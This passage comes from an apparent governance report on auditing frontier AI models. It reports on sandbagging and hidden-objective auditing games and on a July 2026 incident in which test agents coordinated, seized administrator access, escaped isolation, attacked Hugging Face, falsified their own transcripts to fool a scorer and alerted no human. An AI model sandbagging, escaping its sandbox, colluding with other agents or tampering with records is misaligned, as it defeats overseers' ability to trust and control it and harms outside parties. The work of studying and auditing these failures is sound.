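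It is hard to know how far to trust such readings, because researchers usually have no independent way to check what a model recognized. To try to get around this, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention the evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning. Anyone who knows what the symbol means can see from the answer whether the model thinks it is being evaluated.

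Donnelly and colleagues used this model to test three ways of reading activations: ten linear probes (simple detectors for a single pattern), 22 versions of a method that translates activations into words, and a second model that answers questions about the first one's activations. None was consistently better than chance at predicting whether the symbol would appear.

This result is discouraging for anyone who expects white-box access to reveal what a model is thinking, but it may not fully apply to safety tests. When the instructions identified the model as one of the fictional family but did not mention a test, the symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of its answers to a set of exam questions and only 5.0 percent of its replies to a set of harmful requests. The model was therefore mostly recognizing exam questions, so detectors built to find suspicion of a safety test may have been looking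 for something different. Donnelly and colleagues still think their setting was an easy one because the cues were so obvious.

Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But uncertainty about whether recognition affected the results can be enough to stop an assessor from reaching a conclusion. The paper also notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

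### A game of hide-and-seek with sandbagging models

Companies do look for sandbagging. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports no explicit sandbagging. This is reassuring only if sandbagging would leave visible traces in a transcript.

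In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on tests. A blue team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them.

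The red team gave each sandbagger a password that restored its full ability, so the researchers could prove that it was underperforming. One of them, Cedar, was a large model (Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights) trained to imitate a much smaller one unless a string of unusual symbols came before its instructions. It made the sort of mistakes that the smaller model makes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8, but with the password it gave the correct answer of 11. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a small change in how the instructions were indented. The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

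In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception, but could not train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three honest models a more than 90 percent chance of sandbagging, and was confident that only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, should be deployed. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbaggers, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

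In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example of a task raised its scores sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. The team still judged only two models correctly overall. It had rightly suspected Oak but changed its mind because it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would probably have shown that Oak was sandbagging.

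Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct example from the same kind of task as the test always restored the sandbaggers' full ability, but examples from other tasks did not work. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Removing the sandbagging may be enough for a release decision. A board mainly needs to know what the model can do, and an assessor can report the score after fine-tuning without determining why it was lower before. A safety researcher would still want to know why, because a model that conceals its abilities is worrying even if those abilities are modest.

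The game involved one blue team and a handful of models, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. The red team made detection unusually hard by training the models to sandbag without reasoning about it, so the blue team couldn't find evidence in the models' reasoning. But the game may have been too easy in another way, because a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might resist fine-tuning better than one trained to underperform unless given a password.

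### The search for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier game with four teams, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it and to conceal this objective. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model as a customer would, did not find it.

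This result suggests that deeper access helps, but it comes from one model, and only one team had black-box access. It also doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data. If the training data alone would have been enough, a company could let auditors search it without giving them access to the weights, though the training data is also sensitive. Finding out what each resource contributes would require tests that vary access to them separately.

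### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied three auditing tasks. In each task, the "auditor" was a small neural network, or probe, which they trained to answer a question about another model. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which stands for the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's outputs. Higher levels added the model's probabilities or raw scores, and then its hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its computation, one at a time from the output end.

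They trained probes for every combination and connected the combinations that performed equally well, like points of equal height on a map. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. These were the ranges:

| Task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
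| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a manipulated response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness gaps.** The probe had to estimate the absolute difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and an auditor who has enough of them can calculate it without knowing how the model produced them.

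**Manipulated responses.** In this task, the developer may respond to an auditor's query by running the model on a different input and passing off the result as the answer. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that led to the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

They measured success with AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a random manipulated response than to a random honest one. With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed near 0.50, the level of guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the probe's size. The model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains traces of what the developer actually fed into the model.

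These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though the best combinations scored higher. The result still matters for oversight because no number of outputs could substitute for access to the model, so an auditor who suspects a company of faking its answers can't settle the question by requesting more of them.

**Lies.** For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which language models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, it did slightly better with only 100 transcripts (0.92) and reached 0.98 with 3,000.

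Further layers added 0.01 or less each. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer over the reply and compressed it to 256 numbers before giving it to the probe, which is far less information than the weights contain. An auditor could ask for these summaries without asking for the model, although the researchers did not test whether the summaries could leak anything valuable.

The value of access differed between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognize from the text. Mistral's model was also the exception to the general pattern. Its probes kept improving with deeper layers, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model might therefore suit another badly.

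The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, such as when a model denied knowing something because the user had said he wanted to cause harm. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so the probe would rank a lie below an honest reply about one time in three. On one type of lie, the probes for two of the models did about as well as guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, probably because they learned details specific to the lies they trained on.

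This is a serious limitation for safety work because the most important lies to catch are the ones nobody has thought of yet. A probe that scores 0.98 in a report might be very good at catching models told to lie, but bad at catching a model that lies without being told to. A director who sees the score should ask what kinds of lies the probe was tested on.

### Does deeper access stop paying?

A company that doesn't want to give more access to its models could cite some of these results in its defense. If one hidden layer provides nearly all the benefit in lie detection, and measuring fairness requires hardly any access, demanding the whole model seems unreasonable.

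The best additional evidence for this objection is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses. The agent identified the behavior 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0 percent of the time with the best tool. That was a black-box tool that used a helper model to generate many varied openings for the target to continue. The next two best were also black-box tools of this kind.

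Tools that used the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with no extra tool. One method, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3 percent, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false leads.

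These results are a good reason not to assume that a white-box audit is better than a black-box one. But they don't show that an assessor needs only the access customers get. The study's black-box methods included making the model continue raw text outside the chat format, or begin its reply with words the investigator had chosen. A company can withhold those options from customers, so an assessor may need special permission even for black-box work.

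The best tools also lost most of their advantage when the models were hard to audit. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it, so a more capable investigator might learn more from the same access. They also warn that behaviors planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

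Most importantly, neither study let the auditor retrain the model, though fine-tuning produced the clearest gain in the sandbagging game. Goyal and colleagues varied how much of the model the auditor could see, and *AuditBench* included some tools that temporarily altered activations. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore mostly about seeing more of a model's internals. It doesn't show that permission to run experiments would be of little use, and such permission seems very useful for finding suppressed abilities.

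### Who has to do the experiments

Opus 4.6's odd refusal illustrates why safety researchers need to experiment. The staff who investigated it had to notice it, form a theory about a false excuse, and then choose what to look at inside the model. A company could have given them a record of the relevant activations only if somebody had already known which ones would matter. Researchers can't know that in advance for this kind of work, because each result determines the next experiment.

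Not every safety researcher needs every kind of access. Someone measuring how often the product refuses harmful requests needs only its outputs, and someone estimating a fairness gap should ask for more queries before asking for activations. Staff who test for dangerous abilities need a version of the model without safeguards and the means to fine-tune it. Those who study deception need the raw chain of thought. They also need the activations, despite the poor results so far, because any suspicion the model did not write down would have to show up there.

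A company's own staff can usually run these experiments to find out what a model can do, and they know its training better than any outsider. But when the experiments are meant to check whether the company has misreported its model's behavior, an outside assessor should run them, and she will need more than the outputs the company chooses to send.

A director does not need this access herself. The second premise holds for her if a competent person has run the experiment and the finding includes its limits. "We found no sandbagging" could mean that evaluators spent a week fine-tuning the model or an afternoon reading transcripts. A more useful finding would be that the evaluators fine-tuned the model on the hacking exercises, its score rose from 62 to 70, and they did not have time to do the same for biology.

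She also needs to know when the experiment failed. A board could respond to METR's three incompatible time horizons, or to the evaluator's refusal to issue an assessment, by delaying a release or paying for better tests, but only if nobody has reduced these findings to a single score before they reach the board.

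## What incident logs showed in the Hugging Face investigation

Since an incident has already happened, the company's logs may contain everything an overseer needs to know about it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of this, because outside investigators later read both the record of what the agents did and the reasoning the agents wrote while doing it.

### The attack and its discovery

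In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model, with fewer safeguards than its public products. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Some of them exchanged messages through a shared internal system and then reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and read private data, until Hugging Face locked them out.

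OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert on July 19 pointed OpenAI towards its own systems. It found evidence implicating its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI said in a security conference talk that it learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

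An incident log updated on July 15 therefore could not have mentioned the attack, but it could have mentioned an outage. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents brought down the internal system they were using to communicate. Security staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff paused some evaluations and, on July 6, switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages agents had left. The experiments resumed on July 7. An accurate log entry could have read "Agents took administrator control of an internal system," which should have alarmed a director, or just "Outage; cause found; system replaced."

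Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several other warning signs. The security news site CyberScoop (2026) reports that the underlying behavior had emerged in May.

### The terms of the investigation

On July 29 OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, would assess how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

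The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the behavior. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The agreement left out how training had produced the behavior, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were effective.

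OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. It also supplied a copy of the agents' main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could put the model back in the same situation with one change, such as a solvable exercise, and see whether it still looked for a way to cheat. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent, including a version without the usual safeguards, but they used it to read the transcripts.

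METR had recently asked for more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR's staff got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts.

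### Summaries, actions and reasoning

OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that its models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained access to the internet. This is true, and a director could act on it, but it doesn't indicate the scale of the incident, because it would also have been true if only three agents had been involved.

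This table compares what each kind of record could show. The transcripts combine actions with reasoning, so the division between the last two columns is approximate.

| | Early public accounts | Actions and messages | Raw chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | The names of the models, but no count of agents | About 1,200 used the message board; about 700 of them joined the attack | Helped to identify who had joined |
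| Coordination | Little detail | Assignments, shared files, requests to wait, vetoes | Why agents accepted assignments that could ruin their own chances |
| Motive | To steal the benchmark's answers | Compatible with more than one motive | Mostly to learn how the scoring worked |

The messages alone showed large-scale coordination. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. But investigators needed the agents' reasoning to explain why others went along. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, and wrote in their reasoning that the results would help their peers.

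In an early account in July, OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face's forensic analysis, which logged roughly 17,600 automated actions, seemed to support this, and Fortune (2026) also thought the agents were looking for answers. This interpretation was reasonable because the agents had broken into a site that hosts datasets and searched for material about their exercises.

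The agents' reasoning suggested instead that they wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

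Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. The July account of the motive was therefore incomplete but had some basis.

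A board might respond differently to the two motives. If the agents were only trying to get answers, the company could block access to the answers, but if they were trying to deceive a checker, the company has to worry about every automated check it runs on its models and the records those checks rely on.

The reasoning also showed that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out. An action log would have shown that no agent alerted a human, but the investigators needed the reasoning to find that only three to six agents had considered it. Some of these treated it as somebody else's job, and others saw no way to do it. A safety researcher would want to know which was more common, because the company can add a reporting channel much more easily than it can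 fix indifference.

### Why the later datasets mattered

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for known signs of the break-in. The investigators began with about 80 and received about 200 more during the first visit, along with the full message board late on the last day. They said in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material.

On the second visit, the investigators tested how much their transcripts were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six. It also ran a larger version of the test, which suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

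The investigators had already asked for a broader set of transcripts on August 3. OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would take substantial time, but after the test it collected more and invited them back. This time it included every transcript in which an agent had accessed the main message board during the incident. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to an agent or script in the set. They estimated they now had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

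The broader set allowed the investigators to correct some basic mistakes. The word "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was usually the name of the agent handing out so many of the assignments. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The investigators may not have needed more transcripts to discover the falsification, which they eventually found in at least 96 of about 1,300. If the first 80 transcripts had been a random sample, the chance that at least one contained a falsified action would have been over 99 percent. They weren't a random sample, but the investigators may well have already had examples in July without noticing them. Their first search for deception missed this kind of tampering, and they found it only by following up on the results of that search,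 so having time to look again may have helped as much as having more transcripts.

### Falsified and incomplete transcripts

In the falsified passages, the transcript showed an agent doing something on its computer other than what it had really done, or showed a result that the action had not produced. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, an agent appeared to run a simple command and get back a word that the command could not have printed. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about fooling people, although people were reading the same transcripts.

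The 96 cases come to about 7 percent, which is probably an underestimate because the search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. The figure covers only agents that used the message board during one week, not the rest of OpenAI's logs. The main findings probably still hold, because they rest on hundreds of transcripts and on messages from a separate source. Wijk and colleagues looked for larger deceptions and found none, but could not rule them out.

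The agents showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning. After a successful test, one of them wrote that the fake result had appeared as promised, so the reasoning helped expose the false actions. In this case, a company that shared the action logs but withheld the raw chains of thought would have given overseers the record the agents had tampered with, without the reasoning that helped expose the tampering. Future agents' reasoning might be less revealing, particularly since models don't always write down what they suspect or intend.

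Other parts of the record were missing. Replacing the internal system on July 6 had wiped the earlier messages. Restarts of the agents' computing environments erased the record of an estimated 3 to 4 percent of their activity, and some transcripts broke off early. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had administrator permissions on the machines that held it, so they could have edited it before it was copied, though the investigators thought this unlikely.

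An overseer should therefore ask for at least one record that the agents could not have reached. Hugging Face's own logs provided such a record for the end of the attack, confirming when the agents lost access. To check their estimates of when events happened inside OpenAI, the investigators asked the company for the exact times of 20 actions. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

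### Thirty excerpts

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 excerpts from the raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of them to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They put the paraphrases in curly brackets and marked the places where they were unsure what the original meant.

This did not harm the private conclusions, since the investigators had read the excerpts in full and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It seems to have done little harm to the public conclusions either, since the investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But readers lost some of their ability to check those conclusions. They can't tell whether a paraphrase makes an agent sound more deliberate than it was. In one case, the investigators chose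 not to paraphrase an agent's reasoning about whether its falsified record would work because the reasoning was so ambiguous, so readers don't see it at all.

OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model, and this redaction may matter more. The investigators said the details removed about the restarts were not material, but they gave no such assurance about the training. A reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's other models are likely to behave the same way would probably look for that context first.

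The restriction on excerpts is also hard to justify as a defense against copying. A hundred short passages would be far too few for distillation. They could conceivably reveal something about OpenAI's training methods, but OpenAI could have checked each excerpt for that, as it did with the rest of the report.

### Was it independent?

Some critics argue that nobody in another industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the evidence, could redact the result, and can decide whether to invite the investigators back. The three investigators had six days and could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. To read the evidence, they relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn once they saw that agents were already coordinating on the first day of the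 period.

The investigators concede much of this. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment in drafting and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. They also report that the AI readers made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another described an agent's attempt to plant malicious code without making clear that it was malicious. They could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. In their defense, they say that people could not have read so much material in the time, and that OpenAI was forthcoming, twice invited them back, and gave them more data when they showed they needed it.

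The critics are right that an investigation that excludes training can't explain why the agents behaved as they did, and that it shouldn't reassure anyone about the next model. They are less persuasive on whether the work was worth doing, because if the investigators had withdrawn, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own agents. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues at least describe the instructions, which were to use only the specified flaw and included a warning that other approaches would fail.

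OpenAI ended the period on July 13 because that was the last day of meaningful attacks on Hugging Face, and outside evidence supports that date. OpenAI said it started the period on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, but the investigators did not have permission to check this.

### Whether California required a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers have 15 days after discovering an incident, or less if there is an imminent risk of death or injury.

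Three of the law's four categories don't seem to fit the July attack. One covers tampering with or stealing a model's weights and another covers losing control of a model, but both require a death or injury, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

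The fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. The agents falsified OpenAI's records, but OpenAI could reply that they were trying to fool a scorer and not its monitoring, and that small tests did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. On balance, the law perhaps required a report, but lawyers could disagree.

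If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its deadline for reporting it was August 4. The outside investigators learned of the falsified transcripts only during their visit on August 15 and 16. Unless OpenAI's staff had found them earlier, the company could not have known by the deadline about some of the best evidence that reporting was required.

A report would not have given the state much information. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. CalMatters (2025) explains that companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators and the governor see, and that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. The public therefore can't use such a request to find out whether OpenAI filed one. Large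 developers must also send the same office periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* notes, but these summaries cover expected risks and can't replace an account of what went wrong.

### What a board should ask for

A director did not need the transcripts on July 21 to decide that OpenAI should isolate its test systems properly. She could have decided that from a one-page summary. Whether the summary was good enough for her later decisions would have depended on its answers to some further questions:

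- **When did anyone first notice something, and when did they understand it?** The board should see related events that staff had already closed, such as the outage of July 4.
- **How many agents took part, out of how many, and how did staff count them?**
- **How did staff choose the records they read?** They should test what share of the known activity those records cover, as the investigators did with 100 random messages.
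- **Could the agents have changed the records?** If so, the summary should identify a separate record that agrees with them.
- **Who read the raw reasoning?** If an AI did most of the reading, the board should know which model it was and how much a person checked. Any claim about motive should come with the main alternative.
- **Which safeguards were off, and would they have stopped it?** OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The outside investigators thought it likely that the hacking filters would have blocked many of the actions, but it was not their job to test this. A board could use that finding to demand stricter conditions for tests without safeguards.
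- **What did the investigation leave out, and who decided that?**

The board should also ask for a second report once someone has read the reasoning, and that report should mark any changes from the first. In this case, the public account of the motive changed after about a month.

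## Letting overseers use a model without holding a copy

An assessor can fine-tune a model on the company's machines without having a copy of the weights. But companies and researchers often argue about "access to the weights" without saying whether they mean having a copy or running experiments on the model.

### Four relations to an asset

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether fine-tuning would raise a model's score of 62 on the hacking exercises. She could:

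- hold a copy of the weights and fine-tune it on her own machines;
- run the experiment herself on the company's servers, where the file stays;
- have a specialist she trusts run it there on her behalf;
- receive a specialist's finding, such as "the score rose to 70 after a week of fine-tuning".

An overseer who directs a specialist chooses the question and can order another experiment if the result is strange, rather than receiving only a finding and relying on somebody else to have asked the right question.

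The risk of theft falls most when an overseer uses the model on the company's servers instead of holding a copy. On those servers, the company can log her requests, limit how much data leaves, and close her account.

Published definitions of white-box access blur this difference. Hurel and colleagues define it as full access to a model's weights, architecture, training data and development documentation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines it as access that includes activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, all of which a server can provide without releasing the weights. A security officer who uses the first definition may think a researcher asking for white-box access wants a copy of the weights, the company's most valuable file, when remote access would be enough.

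An assessor with only a login can still collect answers for distillation, find out how to defeat the safeguards, or learn a training method and remember it. How much of this she can do depends on the access arrangement.

### A restricted interface

With a restricted interface, an assessor can request certain operations on the model but can't open the file containing its weights. Suppose she wants to train a lie detector on the model's activations and uploads 2,000 transcripts. The server checks that her account is allowed to request activations, runs the model on each transcript, averages one layer's activations over the reply, compresses the average to 256 numbers, and sends her the result. At four bytes per number, she receives about 2 megabytes in total. A one-terabyte weights file is roughly 500,000 times larger.

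The compression matters because raw activations can take up more space than the model's weights. If the model has 80 layers and each produces 8,000 numbers for every word fragment, a reply of 500 fragments generates 320 million numbers. At two bytes each, 2,000 such replies take up 1.28 terabytes. Raw activations would also reveal the model's width and number of layers, so a company that keeps its architecture secret would want to return only summaries.

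To fine-tune a model, the assessor uploads her training examples and chooses a few settings. The company trains a temporary copy on its own servers, gives her a name to query it by, and deletes it when she has finished. She never receives the weights, but the copy may help with things the public model refuses to do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious assessor could use a version without refusals to carry out a real cyberattack. They add that an assessor who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns things that would help an attacker.

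The company could run an overseer's exercises itself and return only the scores, but then she couldn't read the answers to check the scoring.

An interface has drawbacks for the assessor too. The company can see her tests and could train its next model on them. She also has to trust that the server ran the model she asked for. And she can perform only the operations the company's engineers have built in, so if she wants to alter the activations halfway through a reply, she may have to wait for someone to add that option.

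### Work on company machines

An assessor who works on site at the company can write her own experiments. Before she arrives, the company screens her and she signs a nondisclosure agreement. She gets a company laptop and an account that expires on a set date, and she reads the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. The company logs which files she opens and reviews her notes and results before they leave the premises. Charnock and colleagues list most of these measures and point out that other industries use them routinely.

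Short visits of this kind can be productive. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic earlier in 2026.

When an assessor works on site, the information exposed is mainly what she can remember. If she works for several developers, she might unintentionally pass a method from one to another. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing some information only to part of the auditing team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust the members who saw it.

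Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reports that companies have discussed further measures, including having employees observe the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might catch someone copying a training recipe, but she would also learn which questions worried the assessors, and other staff would probably speak less freely in front of her. Exclusivity would prevent some leaks, but an assessor who works at two companies can tell when one has much weaker monitoring than the other.

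Assessors also have to protect what they learn, as described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or see its answers. New employees practice handling sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR warns staff not to bet on public prediction markets about things they may know from work. It also warns that even confirming it lacks access to something reveals information.

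These precautions are sensible, but METR is still a target. In August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. If METR had been storing copies of unreleased weights, attackers would have had much more to gain.

### Secure enclaves

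A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read them. The company and the assessor first agree on a program, such as one that runs a set of tests on the model and reports the score. The chip loads the program and issues a signed record of what it loaded. Once both sides have checked the record, the company sends its encrypted weights, the assessor sends her encrypted tests, and each side releases its key only to the enclave. The program then runs and outputs only what both sides agreed to release.

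An enclave can hide the assessor's tests from the company and the company's weights from the assessor. It does not prove that the company supplied the weights it deploys, so the assessor still needs to compare the fingerprints of the supplied and deployed weights. If the two sides carelessly choose what the enclave outputs, the output can also leak information, and a hardware flaw could expose both the tests and the weights.

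Charnock and colleagues think this and similar tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time. The researchers also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving a claim about secret data without revealing the data. A company might use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score.

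Enclaves seem best suited to a fixed test that assessors run on many models. They work poorly for investigations in which each result determines the next experiment, because both sides would have to approve a new program each time.

Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI analyze material that is too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary. This could work for a narrow question, but the AI readers in the Hugging Face investigation missed data and misdescribed an attack. Auditors would therefore want to check some of the summaries against the originals.

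### The controls RUSI recommends

Hurel and colleagues sort their recommended controls by the security risk each one addresses. Each control is technical, procedural or contractual, and is the responsibility of the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls are based on six established security principles. The right-hand column illustrates what these principles might mean for an assessor who spends three weeks fine-tuning a model.

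| Principle | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Her account can start fine-tuning jobs but can't open the training code |
| Need-to-know | Only the colleagues working on the experiment learn which model it concerns |
| Data minimization | The server returns scores and 200 transcripts, not the whole archive |
| Time-bound access | Her login stops working on the last day |
| Assume breach | The company plans as if a thief already had her password, and blocks large exports from her account |
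| Proportionality | A team that only sends queries to the model faces lighter checks |

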